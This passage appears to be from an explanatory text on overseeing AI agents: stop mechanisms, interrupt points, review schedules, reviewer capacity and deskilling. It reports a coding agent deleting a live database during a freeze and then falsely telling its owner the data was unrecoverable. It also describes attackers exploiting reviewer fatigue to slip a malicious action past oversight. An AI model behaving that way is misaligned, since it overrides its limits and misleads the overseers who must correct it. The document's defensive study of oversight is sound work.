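|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
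| 116 | Karlsruhe starts trying to phone Zurich, which is responsible for both aircraft |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | Zurich's own conflict alert sounds, but nobody hears it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |

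The controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger more than two minutes before the collision, which was enough time to prevent it. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but technicians there had disconnected the direct lines for maintenance. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and they couldn't reach him.

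In Zurich, one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict alert, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus. By the time he finished his first instruction to the Tupolev, the two aircraft were already closer than the rules allowed.

His instruction was late but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't intervened, according to the BFU. The two aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both descended. The controller couldn't know what TCAS had instructed. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus.

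The BFU partly blamed incomplete and contradictory rules about TCAS. It held that pilots should always follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says a later version of the system is better at reversing its instructions when two aircraft climb or descend together.

An agent's overseer could create the same kind of conflict. Suppose an automated check detects the mistaken cancellations and has the agent reinstate the orders, while the manager, unaware of this, buys the same parts from a second supplier by phone. Either correction would have worked alone, but together they leave the factory with twice the stock it needs. Someone has to decide beforehand which correction takes priority, and the manager has to be able to see what the software has already done.

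### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, failed on 1 August 2012, the people watching it still took about 45 minutes to stop it. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server then kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already bought or sold enough.

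Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. The company ended up with around $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

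Noticing the problem therefore took far less time than stopping it. Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technical staff looked for the cause while the software went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program there too. They would have done better to disconnect the system first and diagnose it afterwards. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

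An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. At the average rate Knight built up its positions, the account would have reached that limit in about one second. No person could have responded in that time, however well the screen was designed.

### How quickly agents do damage

The best-known agent failures are less well documented because the evidence comes from the owners' accounts rather than from investigators. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Once the deletion had run, interrupting the agent could not undo it. The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it from an earlier version. An agent may therefore be wrong about whether its damage is reversible,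 and an overseer who believes it may give up on recovery too early.

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agents did their damage more gradually, so it made sense for her to run to her computer. Goldman doesn't report how many minutes this took or how many emails Yue could have saved with a stop button on her phone.

These cases differ in how the harm grows. Deleting a database is a single act, so responding a minute later is no better than responding the next day, unless there is a backup. Deleting an inbox message by message, or trading shares by the million, does more harm the longer it continues, so even a late stop prevents some of it. If an agent sends six wrong emails a minute, stopping it after ten minutes instead of an hour prevents 300 of them.

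### What a stop command has to reach

An overseer who presses stop may halt only the part of the agent they can see. By then, the mailbox agent may have queued forty emails to go out at nine, given a subordinate agent a list of suppliers to contact, and scheduled a follow-up for the next morning. If the stop command ends only the main agent's current task, all of this could still go ahead.

Knight's software had a similar fault. One part had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the part sending orders to the market never received this information. An agent that has stopped can likewise leave its subordinate agents working on a task nobody wants any more.

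One way around this is to cut off access where the actions leave the system. Revoking permission to send from the mailbox stops the queue, the subordinate agents and the scheduled jobs from sending through it, including any that the manager has forgotten. But some services keep accepting an access key for a while after the owner cancels it, and revoking access doesn't recall emails already sent. It can also leave work half finished, so the manager needs a list of what the agent was doing.

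The manager can test this with a drill like the ones in chemical plants. The manager asks the agent to queue twenty harmless emails to the manager's address and has a subordinate agent send twenty more. The manager then presses stop and counts how many still arrive. The stopping time is the time between pressing stop and the last email. Since developers often change their agents, the manager should repeat the drill after major updates.

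### Which harms leave time for a person

Whether the manager can be the main protection against a mistake depends mostly on how long the mistake stays reversible:

| Mistake by the mailbox agent | Time before the harm is irreversible | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chases a supplier too often | Days | Regular review by the manager |
| Cancels an order the supplier can reinstate | Hours | An alert, with an automatic hold if nobody answers |
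| Sends the same wrong date to hundreds of customers | Seconds to minutes | An automatic limit on the number of emails |
| Sends a confidential file or a payment to the wrong person | None | A block before the action |

Partnership on AI notes that actions an agent takes through other companies' services may be reversible only under certain conditions. For example, the cancelled order belongs in the last row of the table if the supplier resells parts immediately.

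Chemical plants plan on having only half of the available time, and applying that rule to the second row is a demanding test. A manager who leaves at five on Friday and returns at eight on Monday can take 63 hours to respond, so the factory could rely on that manager alone only if the supplier held cancelled orders for more than five days. If a phone alert reliably gets an answer within an hour, a two-hour hold would be enough. Paying somebody to be on call may therefore improve safety more than giving the manager a better screen.

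Automatic stops have drawbacks too. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent in real time can cost about as much as running it, and that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm people or miss serious failures. A milder first response can reduce the harm from false alarms. Under ETCS, some trains apply the ordinary brake first, because frequent emergency braking damages both the train and the track. Similarly, software could first suspend only the agent's cancellations, and cut off its access to the whole mailbox only if the problem continues.

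Stopping an agent is dangerous in some jobs. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a security agent that investigates possible attacks. The company loses sales at once if the agent wrongly blocks customers, and an attacker gets into the network if the agent misses an attack. Halting this agent could leave the network unprotected, so its designers have to decide in advance what should take over when it stops.

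## Where should an agent stop for a human decision?

Because stopping can do harm, an agent's designers have to choose where it stops as carefully as they choose its permissions. An *interrupt point* is a place in the work where the agent must stop, or can safely be stopped, for a human decision. For each one, someone has to decide in advance what the agent does if no answer comes. Railways, air traffic control and process plants have had rules for this for decades, and the rules differ mainly because a train can stand still but an aircraft has to keep flying.

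### A train's permission runs out at a set point

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train runs on a *movement authority*. *Appendix A to TSI OPE* (2019), a set of operating rules from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines this as permission to move to a specific location with supervision of speed. The target speed at that location, called the end of authority, is zero. If the line is clear, the signalling system extends the authority well before the driver has to brake. The train can therefore run for hours without stopping, although it only ever has permission for the next stretch.

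If a train's authority to move isn't extended, the train stops. The EU's *Common operational principles and rules* requires a driver who has no authorisation at the expected time, and doesn't know why, to inform the signaller. The train can pass the end of its authority only if the signaller gives a formal instruction. If the system trips the train, the emergency brakes stay on until it stops, and the driver needs another instruction from the signaller to continue in the same direction.

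ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines a danger point beyond a train's end of authority. The front of the train can reach that point without creating a hazard. An agent's limit needs a similar margin. If the factory can absorb $5,000 of mistaken orders, the mailbox agent should stop for approval at perhaps $4,000, because a subordinate agent may already have placed another order.

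Railways also record overruns consistently. The definition in ERA's *End of authority passed without permission* covers limits set by a computer, a signal, a stop board or a spoken authorisation. A company could likewise log every time an agent passes a limit, even one that someone only typed into a chat.

Even on a railway, stopping at once can be the wrong response. The operating rules include "non stopping areas", where it may not be safe or suitable for a train to stop. In the Brenner Base Tunnel under the Alps, a train on fire will keep going until it reaches the next emergency station, according to BBT SE's *The Brenner Base Tunnel*. There, passengers can walk through escape doors to a separate central tunnel with fresh air.

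### An aircraft needs somewhere to wait

A pilot's clearance also has an end, the *clearance limit*, which is normally the destination airport but can be a point along the way. Under the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, controllers should clear the aircraft onward at least five minutes before it gets there, whenever possible. A pilot who is three minutes away and has heard nothing starts slowing to holding speed. A pilot who reaches the limit and still has no further clearance flies the holding pattern on the chart. If the chart has none and the pilot can't get instructions, the pilot flies a standard pattern while asking for further clearance, and controllers keep the aircraft's altitude there free of other traffic.

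Circling uses fuel, so an aircraft can't do it indefinitely. When a controller expects a delay, the FAA's *Section 6. Holding Aircraft* requires the holding instructions to include an expect-further-clearance time, which lets the pilot judge whether there is enough fuel to wait.

That time matters even more if the radio fails. eCFR's *IFR operations*, an American federal regulation, requires a pilot in cloud to follow the last assigned route and leave the clearance limit at the expected time. If the pilot never received a time and the limit isn't the start of a landing approach, the pilot continues on reaching it. In clear weather, the pilot stays in it and lands as soon as practicable.

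A pilot who has a working radio but no clearance waits. If the radio fails, the pilot proceeds on a plan that the controllers also know. An agent can make the same distinction. If its request has reached the manager's phone and nobody has replied, it should wait. If the messaging service is down, it needs a fallback that the manager wrote in advance.

### Hold points and interlocks

In a plant or on a construction site, a *hold point* is a stage that work can't pass without an authorised person's consent. American nuclear quality rules require companies to mark any mandatory inspection hold points in their work documents. Many projects also use a weaker version, the *witness point*. The contractor tells the inspector when the work will happen and may go ahead if the inspector doesn't come.

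An *interlock* physically or electronically prevents an action until certain conditions hold, without anyone having to be available to approve it. For example, an interlock can keep a filling valve from opening while the drain is open. This works well for conditions that engineers can measure and specify in advance. A rule that the agent can't pay an invoice without a matching delivery note is also an interlock.

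Stopping a chemical process may take a lot of work. A reactor whose contents give off heat still needs cooling, and often stirring, after the operators stop adding ingredients. ISA-88, an industrial standard for making products in batches, therefore has both a *pause* command, which lets the process run to the next safe stopping place, and a *hold* command, which makes the equipment carry out extra steps to reach a known state. An agent halfway through replacing an order needs the same choice between finishing the replacement and undoing what it has done.

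| Design | If nobody answers | Equivalent for the mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Movement authority | The train stops before the limit | Authority to place orders ends at 8 a.m. unless the manager renews it |
| Clearance limit | The aircraft holds, or follows an agreed plan if the radio has failed | The agent keeps answering routine mail but makes no new commitments |
| Hold point | The work waits | A contract stays in draft |
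| Witness point | The work continues | A reorder goes out at nine unless the manager objects |
| Interlock | The question doesn't arise | Software refuses a payment with no matching delivery |

The witness point is the most convenient of these and the easiest to misuse, because an overseer's absence counts as consent. It suits actions that the manager could reverse the next day.

### Choosing a good moment to ask

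Besides taking time to answer, a request also disrupts the manager's other work. In a 2002 experiment, Daniel McFarlane had people play a simple video game while a second task kept interrupting them. The interruptions came immediately, on a fixed schedule, when software judged that the player was less busy, or when the player chose to accept them. No method was best on every measure. People who chose when to be interrupted generally performed well but sometimes put off the second task, while those who had to respond immediately were prompt but did worse overall.

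Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey (2008) tested software that delayed notifications until people reached a natural break in editing a diagram or writing a program. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The best kind of break depended on whether the notification was about the task they were doing.

Stopping at boundaries between tasks helps because people have less to keep in mind then. A manager halfway through comparing two quotes is remembering several figures, and a prompt about something else will probably make them forget some of these. In a 2007 field study, Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged people's ordinary computer use and found that an alert led to a detour of nearly ten minutes on average. People then took another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to focused work on the original task. These figures overstate how long memory itself needs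 to recover, because they include time people chose to spend on other things, but they are still large compared with a four-minute review.

An agent can time its request to two breaks, one in its own work and one in the manager's. If it waits until the end of a negotiation with a supplier, it can present one finished proposal instead of explaining several open possibilities. It can then hold the proposal until the manager is between tasks, but the supplier's offer might expire before then, so every request should state when the agent needs an answer. Only requests that can't wait for a break should make the manager's phone ring.

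### Five reasons to stop

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe three ways a review can begin. A rule written in advance can require it, the agent can ask for it, or a program that coordinates several agents can start it after detecting a worrying pattern, such as rising costs. Within these three ways, a designer can choose among at least five kinds of trigger, which behave differently in the example of the misread price list.

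Requiring the agent to stop before irreversible actions would catch the first cancellation, provided the designer had classed cancellations as irreversible. But almost no sent email can be undone, so the designer also has to consider how large the loss could be. The agent can confirm a delivery date by email on its own, but it needs the manager's approval to send an email ending a contract.

The agent could also stop whenever its plan changes. The manager asked it to keep deliveries on schedule, so cancelling fourteen orders is a change of plan. One question would cover all fourteen, and people seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. The change is hard to recognise, though, because an agent that treats cancelling overpriced orders as part of its job won't report a new plan. Software can use cruder signs, such as the first cancellation of the night or the first message to an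 unfamiliar company.

Limits on spending or time can stop an agent even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. However, they allow some damage first, and they can stop the agent halfway through replacing an order. An example specification from Luo and Leon-Garcia stops a small research application after $1 of costs, three minutes or 40 calls to a model, whichever comes first. A warning at 80% of the limit would let the agent finish its current order without starting another.

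Stopping when the agent is uncertain takes little effort and often produces a useful question, but it wouldn't have caught the agent's misreading of the price list, because the agent was confident it was right.

A review on a fixed schedule can reveal slow problems that no single action shows, such as a false note in the agent's memory or a supplier who is getting irritated, but only after they have begun. Triggers that act before the damage usually depend on somebody having foreseen the dangerous action. A long-running agent therefore also needs limits and scheduled reviews, which work even when nobody has predicted the kind of fault.

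### How often should someone review the work?

Each scheduled review takes some of the manager's time, but a longer gap between reviews lets faults run for longer. A manager who knows how much time a review takes and how much harm a fault does while it runs can find the best interval with a short calculation.

Let *c* be the cost of one review, λ the number of faults per hour, and *h* the harm that a fault does per hour until somebody finds it. With a review every *T* hours, reviewing costs c/T per hour. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it runs for T/2 hours on average before the next one. The expected hourly cost is therefore:

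cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, and so:

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a review costs $20, the agent develops one fault every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01), and each fault costs $400 an hour until a review finds it. The review interval with the lowest total cost, *T*, is then √10, or about 3.2 hours. At that interval, reviews and undiscovered faults each cost about $6.32 an hour, for a total of $12.65.

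The manager doesn't need to review exactly every 3.2 hours. Reviewing every two hours or every five hours costs $14 an hour, only about 11% more than the minimum. Reviewing every eight hours costs $18.50 an hour. Bad estimates also have less effect because the formula takes a square root. If faults are four times rarer than the manager thought, the best interval only doubles.

John Young derived a similar formula in 1974 for how often a computer should save its work during a long calculation. Each save takes time, but a crash destroys all work done since the last one. Young found that the best interval between saves is approximately √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). The two formulas match if a review is treated as a save and an hour of undetected fault as an hour of lost work.

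The review formula assumes that faults start at a steady rate, harm builds up evenly, a review takes little time compared with the interval, and the manager finds every fault and ends the harm at once. Finding every fault is the least realistic assumption. If each review has an independent chance *q* of finding a fault, the average fault lasts T(1/q − ½) hours. At *q* = 50%, the best interval in the example drops to about 1.8 hours. But the chances are rarely independent, because a manager who misunderstands a price list at one review will probably misunderstand it at the next.

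The formula doesn't work for irreversible harm. If a fault destroys $10,000 the moment it occurs, the expected loss is λ × $10,000 per hour regardless of the review interval. Reviews then only add to the cost, so the cheapest schedule is never to review, which is absurd safety advice. The money is better spent on blocking the action or requiring human approval before it.

Many purchasing mistakes fall between these cases, because the manager can undo them until a deadline. If a supplier holds a cancelled order for two hours, a review every two hours costs $10 an hour in the example. With one fault every 100 hours, the reviews are worth paying for only if each lost order costs more than $1,000. They should be slightly less than two hours apart, to leave time for the correction to take effect.

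### How many agents can one person review?

Reviews that agents request are harder to schedule. If one person oversees 20 agents that each take 30 actions an hour and escalate 2% of them, that person gets 12 requests an hour. At four minutes each, the requests take up 48 minutes of every hour. Twelve an hour is also at the upper end of the manageable range in plant alarm guidelines.

The remaining 12 minutes aren't really spare. Requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait while the reviewer deals with others. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes, the average wait before a review begins is:

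W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

Here *s* is the review time and ρ is the share of the hour that reviews fill. With *s* = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the average wait is 8 minutes. If the company adds four more agents, reviews fill 57.6 minutes an hour and the wait rises to 48 minutes. With 25 agents, reviews fill the whole hour and the queue tends to keep growing. The same happens with only 20 agents if the reviewer needs an extra minute per request to recover context.

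An escalation rate of 2% may also be optimistic. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype supply-chain application that averaged 9.3 requests for human review and 32.2 tool calls per run, or about one request for every three or four calls. At that rate, the 20 agents would need about a dozen full-time reviewers. The prototype was a demonstration, and a script approved every request, so no person had to handle that workload.

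Grouping requests saves some of the reviewer's time. Sending twelve requests in one hourly batch interrupts the reviewer once instead of up to twelve times, but some requests then wait almost an hour. Actions with longer deadlines can go into the batch.

### When more escalation makes a system less safe

If a reviewer becomes less careful as requests accumulate, each unnecessary request slightly raises the risk of a harmful mistake on later ones. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, deleting files or pushing code to a shared server. A model gave each action a risk score, and any action that scored above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

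The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the chance is 50% after 50 reviews and 20% after 65.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest escalation rate:

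| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when everything went to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the most tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of dangerous actions, so sending a dangerous action to review is always safer than letting it run unchecked. The other requests cause harm by tiring the reviewer before the dangerous one arrives.

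An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer began to tire only after about 100 harmless actions, but adding more eventually defeated that policy too.

Turan states that the simulation assumes fatigue and doesn't measure it in people. A reviewer who gets worse with every request will almost inevitably do better with fewer harmless ones, so the main result follows largely from the formula. The simulated reviewer also never recovers with rest, and it starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of planted commands even early in a session.

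In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, the safest escalation rate under the same assumptions would probably be far lower than 64% to 72%, because Turan chose unusually difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. The labels are also open to dispute. Three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk judged the same actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

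The simulation is most useful as a reason to measure how well reviewers catch faults. A company could plant faults in requests, record how many each reviewer catches after 10, 25 and 50 requests, and use the results to decide how many requests to escalate each day.

### How current products pause and resume

Pausing an agent is now technically easy. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, has a function that stops a run, saves its state and waits indefinitely for an answer. OpenAI's Agents SDK, another toolkit, lets developers mark the tools that need approval, save a paused run and resume it later. A manager can therefore approve a request the next morning without the agent starting again.

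Resuming a paused agent can repeat actions it has already taken. When a LangGraph run resumes, the interrupted step starts again from its beginning, according to the toolkit's documentation. If the agent emails a supplier and then asks for approval within the same step, it may send the email twice. Developers have to make the agent ask for approval before the action, or make sure that repeating the action does no harm.

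A saved state may also be incomplete. Claude Code keeps checkpoints that let a user return files to an earlier version, but they don't cover changes the agent makes through system commands, and no checkpoint can retrieve a sent email. Restoring the agent to Friday evening would erase its memory of the messages it sent the supplier on Saturday, but the supplier would still have them.

Circumstances can also change while the agent waits. A price quote that was valid at 11 p.m. may have expired by 8 a.m. The manager should therefore include conditions in the approval, such as "order if the price is still below $4.10", and the agent should check them again before it acts.

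Products differ in what the person can do at the pause. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, lets the person approve, edit or reject a proposed action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation, or hand control back so that a person can change the details. Editing is valuable in purchasing, where the right answer is often to order less. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in 2025, required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email. An agent that works overnight can't rely on that supervision.

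Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted protocol for how an agent should pause, what it should show the reviewer, and how it should record the decision and continue. Someone who oversees agents from several companies may therefore have to learn several kinds of request, each with its own rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond.

### One night with the supplier agent

The purchasing manager is away from five in the afternoon until eight the next morning. During those hours, the mailbox agent has to keep parts arriving without making commitments the manager would reject. In a procurement example from Luo and Leon-Garcia, routine reorders go through without approval, while a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director with the supporting evidence and the rule that triggered the review. The same division works for the factory, but the factory also has to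 decide what the agent should do when a decision needs approval and everybody is asleep.

Before leaving, the manager gives the agent authority to spend $10,000 with existing suppliers until eight. The amounts here are invented, and another factory would choose its own:

| What happens overnight | What the agent does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| A part runs low, and its price and quantity are normal | Reorders it and makes a log entry | No answer needed |
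| A price differs by more than 10% from the last order | Suspends business with that supplier and continues with the others | Waits until the morning |
| The agent wants to cancel an order | Drafts the cancellation and adds it to a list for that supplier | Keeps the order |
| A supplier offers a long contract | Replies that the manager will respond | Waits until the morning |
| Spending reaches $8,000 | Finishes the current order and starts no others | Continues with routine mail only |
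| A supplier can't deliver parts that the factory needs the next day | Phones the manager, then the production supervisor | After 30 minutes, places one backup order of up to $3,000 |
| Eight o'clock passes with no review | Stops ordering and alerts the supervisor | Continues to receive and sort mail |

The misread price list would now stop the agent at the second row. If that check failed, the fourteen cancellations would still be drafts in the morning, grouped under one supplier. Keeping an order is a reasonable default because the manager can usually cancel it later, while a supplier may not be able to restore a cancelled one. The drawback is that orders for parts the factory doesn't want also stay in place.

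Only the failed delivery justifies waking someone, because it is the only event in the table where waiting could stop production. It is also the only one where the agent may commit money if it asks and gets no reply. This arrangement resembles the pilot's plan for a failed radio, and it works only if the supervisor knows about it too. Otherwise, the factory could buy the same parts twice.

A fraudster could also exploit the exception. A fake message at two in the morning, claiming that a delivery has failed, could lead to a $3,000 order half an hour later. The manager should therefore choose the backup supplier in advance, keep the agent from changing any bank details, and make sure the factory can cancel the order the next day. The $3,000 also has to fit within the night's total. Stopping routine orders at $8,000 leaves only $2,000, so the manager should either lower that limit to $7,000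 or make the backup order smaller.

The manager could also set an alarm for half past midnight and check the log. At one fault every 100 hours, the agent has on average 0.15 faults in a 15-hour night. If each fault costs $400 an hour until the manager finds it, the expected loss is $450 without a night check and $225 with one halfway through. The check is worth it if the manager values uninterrupted sleep at less than $225. If the limits in the table reduce the harm to $50 an hour, the check saves only about $28, which is too little to justify waking up.

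If the agent takes 30 actions an hour and escalates 2% of them, nine requests will be waiting for review at eight o'clock. Reviewing them one by one would take 36 minutes, though grouping them by supplier should shorten that. The agent should list the request with the earliest deadline first, even if another request is for a larger order.

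## Does the overseer still understand the work?

At eight o'clock the purchasing manager starts reviewing the nine requests. One proposes ordering 4,000 brackets from a supplier the manager last spoke to in the spring. A year ago the manager would have known that this supplier quotes prices per hundred, delivers late in August and lowers the price if asked twice. But the agent has handled the account since then, so the manager now judges work he or she no longer does.

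### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this happens, mostly with examples from process plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over depends on three abilities that automation weakens.

Operators lose manual skill if they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. A former expert who is out of practice may take over like a beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

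The second is knowledge of how the process behaves. People learn this by acting on the process and seeing the results, and they recall what they use often. They mostly forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it.

The third is a current picture of the process. Operators who control a plant by hand build this picture up over time, and they remember their predictions and decisions more than raw readings. Bainbridge notes that they may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to act without that preparation.

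Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong. Handling it takes more skill than routine work, but automation has made them less skilled.

A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept.

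These losses may not show at first. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The factory's current manager bought parts for years before the factory started using the agent, but a successor hired to oversee it may never have negotiated a price.

### Taking over after a failure

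*Ironies of Automation* makes its argument without an experiment. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of that argument in 1995 by having people make car navigation decisions, some unaided and others with an expert system, a program that recommends answers. Depending on the group, the system offered advice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person objected, or decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

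In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed than those who had worked by hand. They noticed the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these participants had received decisions passively instead of working them out. The experiment shows how people lose track of a task, but it was too short to show how they lose a skill over years.

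Researchers who later combined 18 experiments found a similar trade-off. More automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do, as an always-on agent does.

A study of airline pilots provides evidence about longer periods. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off. Even so, the group had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls.

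The pilots had more trouble with the thinking the automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they flew the computer's route by hand on arrival, they missed 5 of 48, by an average of about 730 feet.

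The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew with neither the autopilot nor its guidance. Their performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered during automated flight. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. The study had 16 volunteers and no record of their earlier performance, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost.

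This suggests that the purchasing manager will still be able to write a polite email but is more likely to lose the ability to tell when a quote looks wrong.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system.

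According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The difference is about one patient in every 17. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

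The Polish researchers believed the drop in detection was real. The Hospitalist reported that they saw it in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, therefore cautioned against blaming AI alone.

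A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
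|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. This doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also ignores small polyps, which a less attentive doctor may miss first.

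The settings also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish centres were using it routinely at the time of the later examinations. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may search less carefully without it, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is suggestive but unsettled.

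In both countries the doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient. An agent that runs a mailbox takes over the whole task, so its overseer gets much less practice than these doctors did.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

The evidence on developers is mostly indirect. Citing interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, Mitchell and colleagues report that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. They add that experts rely too much on AI when they work just outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

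In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of the developers an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Developers who asked the AI how things worked tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

In this experiment, people spent about an hour learning a skill with an assistant that answered questions. To find out how months of supervising agents affect experienced developers, researchers would have to test how well they debug without help before and after those months, and give the same tests to a group who kept writing code themselves.

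### Could supervision replace the old skills?

Losing a skill matters only if somebody still needs it. Most programmers can't write the machine code their computers run, and this hasn't made software unmanageable. The manager may likewise forget how to chase a late delivery but become good at setting limits, reading logs and recognising the agent's typical mistakes. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often fits this view.

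Learning with AI can also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows that exposure to automation needn't weaken a beginner's skills.

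The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, takes the opposite position. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the feel for when a clause is strategically missing. The example is hypothetical, but it shows the kind of error on which the two views would differ. A supervisor who knows the agent well can catch its familiar mistakes, but noticing an omission probably requires knowledge of the work itself.

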